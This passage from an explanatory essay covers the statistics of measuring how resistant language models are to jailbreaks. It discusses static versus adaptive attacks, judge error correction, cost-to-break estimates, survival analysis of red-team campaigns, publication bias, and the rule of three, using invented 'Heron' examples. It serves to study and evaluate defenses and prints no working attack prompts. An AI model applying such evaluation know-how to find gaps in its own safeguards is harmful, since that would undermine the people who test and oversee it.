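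Attacks usually get onto a fixed list because they worked on older models, and a developer can patch them even without training on the list. A fixed list therefore tends to make newer models look more resistant than they are. *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models* gives a sense of how large this effect can be. Using fixed disguises for harmful requests, Franco's team got 80 successes against Claude Opus 4.8 and 17 against Claude Fable 5 from the same number of attempts, nearly a fivefold improvement. With an attack that adapts to the model's replies, successes fell from 667 to 393, only a 1.7-fold improvement.

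A later version of the study added Claude Fable 5.1. On the two kinds of attack that all three models faced, the success rate was 5.8% for Opus 4.8, 2.7% for Fable 5 and 8.2% for Fable 5.1, so the newest model did worst. But the team had replaced the AI model that writes the attacks before it tested Fable 5.1, and it hasn't rerun Fable 5 against the replacement, so a better attacker could account for some of the decline in resistance. Fable 5 also returned a blank reply to 44% of the attempts, compared with 24% for Fable 5.1. When the models did reply, the adaptive attack succeeded at fairly similar rates, 9.7% and 12.1%. A simpler attack that relies on one persuasive message still did far better against Fable 5.1 (9.5%, up from 0.7%), which is harder to explain by these differences in testing and blank replies. Franco defends the finding that resistance fell, but not the size of the drop.

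Keeping the same judge isn't enough either if its error rates differ between models. Chouldechova and colleagues mention that automated judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's distinctive ways of answering safely for a harmful answer, a mistake they rarely made with other models. If testers know the judge's error rates, they can correct for them:

true rate = (measured rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

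where TPR and FPR are again the judge's rates of recognized successes and false alarms. Suppose a judge measures 6% for two models and recognizes 90% of real successes on both. If its false-alarm rate is 5% on the first model and 2% on the second, the true rates are about 1.2% and 4.5%.

Test sets become less useful over time and eventually need replacing. *Jailbreak Distillation* (2025) describes a way to create new ones with little effort by running existing attacks on a group of development models and keeping a selection of the prompts. The resulting test also worked on models outside the group, with a success rate above the development models' average for 10 of 13 of them.

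Results on a new set can't be compared with older results unless testers also run the new set on an older model. Suppose model B does four times as well as model A on the first set, and model C does twice as well as B on the second. Chaining the two results implies that C is eight times as resistant as A. Chaining also multiplies any bias in favor of the newer model. If each set doubles the newer model's apparent advantage, C is only twice as resistant as A.

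### Comparing the cost to break

If each attempt succeeds with the same probability p, an attacker needs 1/p attempts on average. In the opening example, this is two attempts in the first year and 20 in the second. At $30 per attempt, the average cost to break the model rises from $60 to $600, which matches the tenfold improvement that the count of reports did not show. This average does not depend on how many people tried, but estimating it requires someone to record the cost of failed attempts as well as successful ones.

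Hours of expert time are a common measure of the effort needed to jailbreak a model, but they are less exact than they look. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, Anthropic's researchers estimated how long outside testers had worked by dividing time into equal blocks and counting every block in which a tester sent at least one query. A tester who sends queries at 9:00, 9:50 and 10:40 is counted as working for half an hour with ten-minute blocks, but two hours with one-hour blocks. The researchers chose the block length that best matched the hours testers reported in a survey, though they warn that testers may have overstated their hours. The method is reasonable, and they also estimated its margin of error, but a change from 1,000 to 1,500 hours between two reports could still come from how each team counted.

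People may also be tempted to extrapolate from measurements of expert time. AISI measured a fortyfold rise over six months, which is a doubling roughly every five weeks. If that continued, seven hours would become 280 after another six months and 11,200 after a year, which is more than five years of full-time work.

Two data points can't establish such a trend, because a smooth curve fits any two points exactly and so gives no estimate of how much models vary. The tenfold gap that Davies described between models of about the same age suggests that they vary a lot. The improvement between comparable systems could be as small as fourfold if AISI happened to pair an unusually weak older system with an unusually strong newer one, or as large as 400-fold if the older system was unusually strong and the newer one unusually weak. The doubling time would then be anywhere from about three weeks to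 three months, without accounting for the first expert's use of a jailbreak someone else had published.

Trend estimates can be unstable even with more data. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* tracks the length of hacking tasks that AI models can complete. In November 2025 the institute estimated that this length doubled every eight months, but by February 2026 it had revised the figure to 4.7 months. The first estimate implies 2.8-fold growth over a year, and the second implies 5.9-fold growth. Two later models substantially exceeded both trends, and AISI wrote that it was unclear whether they marked a new trend.

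### When testers stop before they succeed

Tests of strong models often end without a jailbreak, and leaving those tests out of the average cost to break a model makes the model look weaker than it is. Survival analysis, which medical researchers developed for patients who are still alive when a study ends, uses those tests too.

The standard tool is the Kaplan–Meier estimator. *Linux Kernel Recency Matters, CVE Severity Doesn't, and History Fades* (2026) applies it to security data, to estimate how long flaws in the Linux operating system go unfixed when some still have no fix at the end of the study. For jailbreaks, the estimated chance that a model survives t hours of attack is

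S(t) = the product, over every time t<sub>k</sub> up to t at which a jailbreak occurs, of (1 − d<sub>k</sub>/n<sub>k</sub>),

where d<sub>k</sub> is the number of teams that find a jailbreak at that time and n<sub>k</sub> is the number still testing just before it. Suppose six teams attack a model separately.

| Hours | What happens | Teams still testing just before | Estimated chance of surviving this long |
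|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | A team finds a jailbreak | 6 | 5/6 = 83% |
| 10 | A team stops without one | 5 | 83% |
| 20 | A team finds a jailbreak | 4 | 83% × 3/4 = 63% |
| 30 | A team stops without one | 3 | 63% |
| 40 | A team finds a jailbreak | 2 | 63% × 1/2 = 31% |
| 100 | A team stops without one | 1 | 31% |

The estimated chance of survival first drops below 50% at 40 hours, so that is the estimated median. Someone who saw only the three successful tests would calculate an average of 22 hours. Altogether the teams spent 205 hours and found three jailbreaks, or one per 68 hours.

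*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) uses the same approach for AI agents, but counts the attack strategies tried instead of hours. It also proposes summarizing the result in one number, the area under the curve of the share of tasks jailbroken so far. Suppose ten strategies jailbreak two agents on 60% of tasks each, but every successful jailbreak comes at the second strategy for the first agent and at the ninth for the second. Adding up the share of tasks jailbroken after each of the ten strategies gives 5.4 for the first agent and 1.2 for the second, which shows that the second takes more effort to break. The comparison works only if both agents face the same maximum number of strategies.

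Survival analysis assumes that the teams that stop are no different from those that continue. If teams quit because they are getting nowhere, the remaining teams will be the more successful ones, and the model will look weaker than it is. It will look stronger than it is if a company ends a contest because the testers are getting close. The method also can't correct for tests that are never reported.

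An observer can't infer a trend from two lower limits on jailbreak resistance. If one model survives 300 hours of testing and its successor survives 1,000, the successor may be no more resistant, because the first might have survived 1,000 hours too.

### What if the unpublished results were all bad, or all good?

An observer who knows how many tests took place can set limits on the success rate without seeing all the results. *Missing data as data* gives the example of a survey about burglaries. If 99% of a city's residents answer and none reports a burglary, burglaries must be rare, but the same result from 10% of residents is much weaker evidence.

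Suppose a public register shows that testers ran 100 tests of a company's models in each of two years. They published 40 results in the first year, of which 30 were jailbreaks, and 80 in the second, of which 20 were jailbreaks. The published jailbreak rate fell from 75% to 25%. The table shows what the true rate could be under different assumptions about the missing tests.

| Assumption about unpublished tests | First year | Second year |
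|---|---|---|
| None | 30% to 90% | 20% to 40% |
| No more successful than published ones | 30% to 75% | 20% to 25% |
| At least as successful as published ones | 75% to 90% | 25% to 40% |

Without any assumption, the two ranges overlap, so the rate may not have fallen. The second assumption suits independent jailbreakers and academics, who tend to leave out failures. The third suits companies, which have reason to leave out breaches of their own models. Either assumption is enough to show that the rate fell, if it holds in both years.

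The conclusion fails if the bias changes direction. If jailbreakers ran most of the tests in the first year and company bounty programs ran most of them in the second, the ranges would be 30% to 75% and 25% to 40%, which overlap again.

The method also depends on the register, because without one an observer has to guess the number of tests, and a large enough guess makes the range useless. A company could remove much of the uncertainty by announcing each test before it starts.

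### Can statistics correct for publication bias?

Medical researchers often look for missing studies with a funnel plot, a graph of each study's result against its size or precision. Small studies should scatter widely around the true value and large ones should cluster near it, so the points form an upside-down funnel. If small studies with unimpressive results are missing, one side of the funnel has a gap.

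A gap in a funnel plot can have causes other than withheld results. *Quantitative phenotype analysis to identify, validate and compare rat disease models* lists chance, real differences between the groups studied, and small studies that really do have larger effects. The last is likely for jailbreaks, because the strongest attacks are expensive and researchers run them on only a few requests. He et al., for example, ran static attacks on 420 cases and adaptive attacks on 40. The smaller sample would show the higher success rate on the plot, even though the team published both results.

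*Identification of and correction for publication bias* (Andrews and Kasy, 2017 working paper, published in a journal in 2019) estimates how much more likely some results are to be published than others. In its model, a study with result x has a chance q(x) of publication. If studies of a given true effect produce result x with frequency f(x), that result appears among the published studies in proportion to q(x) × f(x). Once researchers know q, they can work backward from the published results to the true effect.

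One way to estimate q is to repeat a set of published studies, using the same methods on new samples from the same populations. If significance did not affect publication, a significant original with an insignificant repeat should be as common as the reverse. If there are 60 pairs of the first kind and six of the second, significant results must be ten times as likely to become public as insignificant ones. Andrews and Kasy applied this approach to experiments in economics and psychology, and estimated that significant results were more than 30 times as likely to appear.

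Their other method compares published studies of different precision, as a funnel plot does, so it needs no replications. Using it, they estimated that minimum-wage studies finding a significant loss of jobs were about three times as likely to be published as those finding no significant effect.

Both methods recover only the ratio between publication rates. They can't distinguish a field that publishes all its significant results and 10% of the rest from one that publishes 10% of its significant results and 1% of the rest. The correction can therefore improve an estimate of p, but it can't determine N, the total number of attempts.

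Jailbreak studies break the assumptions in several ways:

- **Different attacks.** A repeat has to use the original method, but people who retest a defense usually bring a stronger attack. Andrews and Kasy also warn that their method may fail if people publish repeats only when they "debunk" the original, and retests of defenses could easily fit that description.
- **Different targets.** A company may have patched its model since the original study, so the repeat measures something else. The method without repeats does allow every study to have its own true effect, but that effect must be unrelated to the study's precision. If researchers save their costliest attacks for the best-defended models, the two are related.
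- **Different measures.** A success rate for one try and a success rate for the best of 392 tries don't belong on the same scale. Even when every study uses the same measure, the precision of a success rate depends on the rate itself. With 100 requests, the standard error is 5 percentage points if the rate is 50% and 1.4 points if it is 2%. Better defenses would therefore produce a lopsided funnel without anyone hiding anything.

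Another problem is that the method without repeats assumes publication depends on how statistically significant a result is. For a jailbreak paper, it probably depends more on whether the attack is new or beats the previous one.

These corrections could work if researchers drew a random sample of published attacks, repeated each one exactly on a saved copy of the original model, and published every result. Open models would make this possible, but nobody seems to have done it for jailbreaks. Souly and colleagues' retest of 37 jailbreaks comes closest, but they scored the attacks more strictly than the original papers did, so a lower result could come from the scoring rather than from selective publication.

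### What do 400 failures in a row show?

Suppose all 400 people in the opening example's second year had failed. If each had a probability p of succeeding, the chance that all 400 fail is (1 − p)<sup>400</sup>, which drops to 5% when p is about 0.75%. An observer could therefore be 95% confident that the true success rate was below about 0.75%. When none of n attempts succeeds, this upper limit is approximately 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, recommends the rule for trials in which no patient suffered side effects, but only after asking how hard the researchers looked for them.

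The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but adaptive attempts aren't, because each one builds on the last. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, argues that the unit to count is the whole campaign, so an expert who sends 100 prompts and learns from every reply has run one trial. Kaur works for a security vendor, but this point is easy to check, and it greatly changes what an observer can infer from 400 failures.

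| Who made the 400 attempts | Independent trials | Upper limit on the chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 400 people, one unrelated attempt each | 400 | 0.75% per attempt |
| Software, using 40 groups of ten similar prompts | About 210 | About 1.4% per attempt |
| Four experts, 100 adaptive attempts each | 4 | 53% per campaign |
| One expert, 400 adaptive attempts | 1 | 95% per campaign |

The second row uses a standard correction for similar prompts. It divides the number of attempts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the size of each group and ρ (here 0.1) measures how similar the results within a group are. Kaur treats this as a rough guide and recommends a fuller statistical model for published results. The last row shows that one failed campaign is compatible with a method that works 95% of the time.

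A failed attack is also stronger evidence of resistance if the attack would probably have worked on a weak model. Suppose an attack breaks 90% of weak models and 10% of strong ones. A single failure is then nine times as likely with a strong model. If the attack instead breaks 85% of strong models, even five failures in a row are only about 7.6 times as likely with a strong model. A high success rate against weak models therefore doesn't by itself make an attack a good test.

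Testers can check their attack by running it on a system they know can be broken. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (2022) did this for image classifiers, by modifying each classifier so that every picture was certain to have an alteration that would fool it. The attack in one defense's original evaluation found that alteration only 4% of the time, because of a flaw in the code, so its failure to break the defense was almost no evidence that the defense worked.

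Kaur also compares a test with no failures to a test with one. Suppose a benchmark has 520 prompts and a model gives harmful answers either 1% or 0.5% of the time. No harmful answers would favor the lower rate by about 14 to 1. One harmful answer would still favor it by about 7 to 1, because the higher rate would produce about five on average. A report of a single failure can therefore be good news. The test is nearly useless for much rarer harms, since a perfect score favors a rate of 0.05% over 0.1% by only 1.3 to 1.

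### A procedure for reading a new report

A report should change a reader's mind only if it was more likely to appear in one situation than in the other. In terms of odds,

new odds that resistance improved = old odds × (chance of seeing this report if it improved) / (chance of seeing this report if it didn't).

Nobody can calculate these chances exactly, but five steps help in estimating them.

1. Find out who ran the test, and count all the coverage of it as one report.
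2. Look for the denominator, including the number of tries per request and any other models or methods the testers tried.
3. Check what they attacked. A model without its filters isn't the product people use, and results for open-weight models say little about closed ones, which Davies found about 15 times as hard to compromise.
4. Check whether the test was static or adaptive. A new model's good result on old attacks deserves a discount, as does an old attack's success on an unprotected model.
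5. Ask what the source would have published if the result had been the opposite. If the answer is nothing, ask how many chances the source had to get a result it liked.

In an invented example, three newspapers run the headline "Heron 3 chatbot fails 92% of safety tests". All three rely on one report from a company that sells filters. The company used 50 requests and allowed up to 20 tries for each. It ran adaptive attacks on the model without the developer's own filters, and it didn't test the previous version, Heron 2. Last year, a university team reported a 60% attack success rate against Heron 2 with a single try per request.

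If every request is equally vulnerable, a 92% success rate in 20 tries means about 12% per try. Heron 3 could therefore be five times as resistant as Heron 2, even though it seems worse, or the two teams may have used different attacks. If the filter company had failed to break Heron 3, it would probably have published nothing or picked another model. A reader might guess that a headline like this had a 90% chance of appearing if Heron 3 is no more resistant than Heron 2, and an 80% chance if it is more resistant. A reader who had thought improvement was 50% likely should then put it at 47%. Heron 2's score on the same test would be much more informative than the 92%.

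An invented headline about a defense reads, "Heron 3 withstands 1,000 hours of expert attack". The developer hired 25 testers for 40 hours each. They sent 100,000 prompts to the finished product, with its filters on, and found no universal jailbreak. If the prompts were independent, the success rate per prompt would almost certainly be below 0.003%. But the testers adapted their attacks, so the test should be counted as 25 campaigns, and the chance that a similar campaign would succeed could be as high as 11%.

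The testers signed non-disclosure agreements, so the developer could have kept a bad result quiet. Suppose such a test has a 90% chance of ending without a jailbreak if Heron 3 is an improvement, and a 30% chance if it isn't. If the developer had announced the test in advance and promised to publish the result, the headline would raise a reader's confidence in an improvement from 50% to 75%. If it ran five such tests and publicized only the best, it would have had an 83% chance of at least one ending without a jailbreak even if Heron 3 were no improvement, so the reader's confidence should rise only to about 55%.

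Heron 2 results from the same 25 testers could outweigh all of this. Suppose 15 of them had broken that model within 40 hours. If Heron 3 were no harder to break and the testers worked independently, the chance that all 25 would fail would be about one in nine billion. Even a developer that published only the best of five tests would have almost no chance of getting that result by luck. The testers may have shared ideas, and the developer may have fixed only the weaknesses they found last time, so the result wouldn't show how well Heron 3 would resist a new method. But it would be strong evidence that Heron 3 is harder to break with the methods those testers used.
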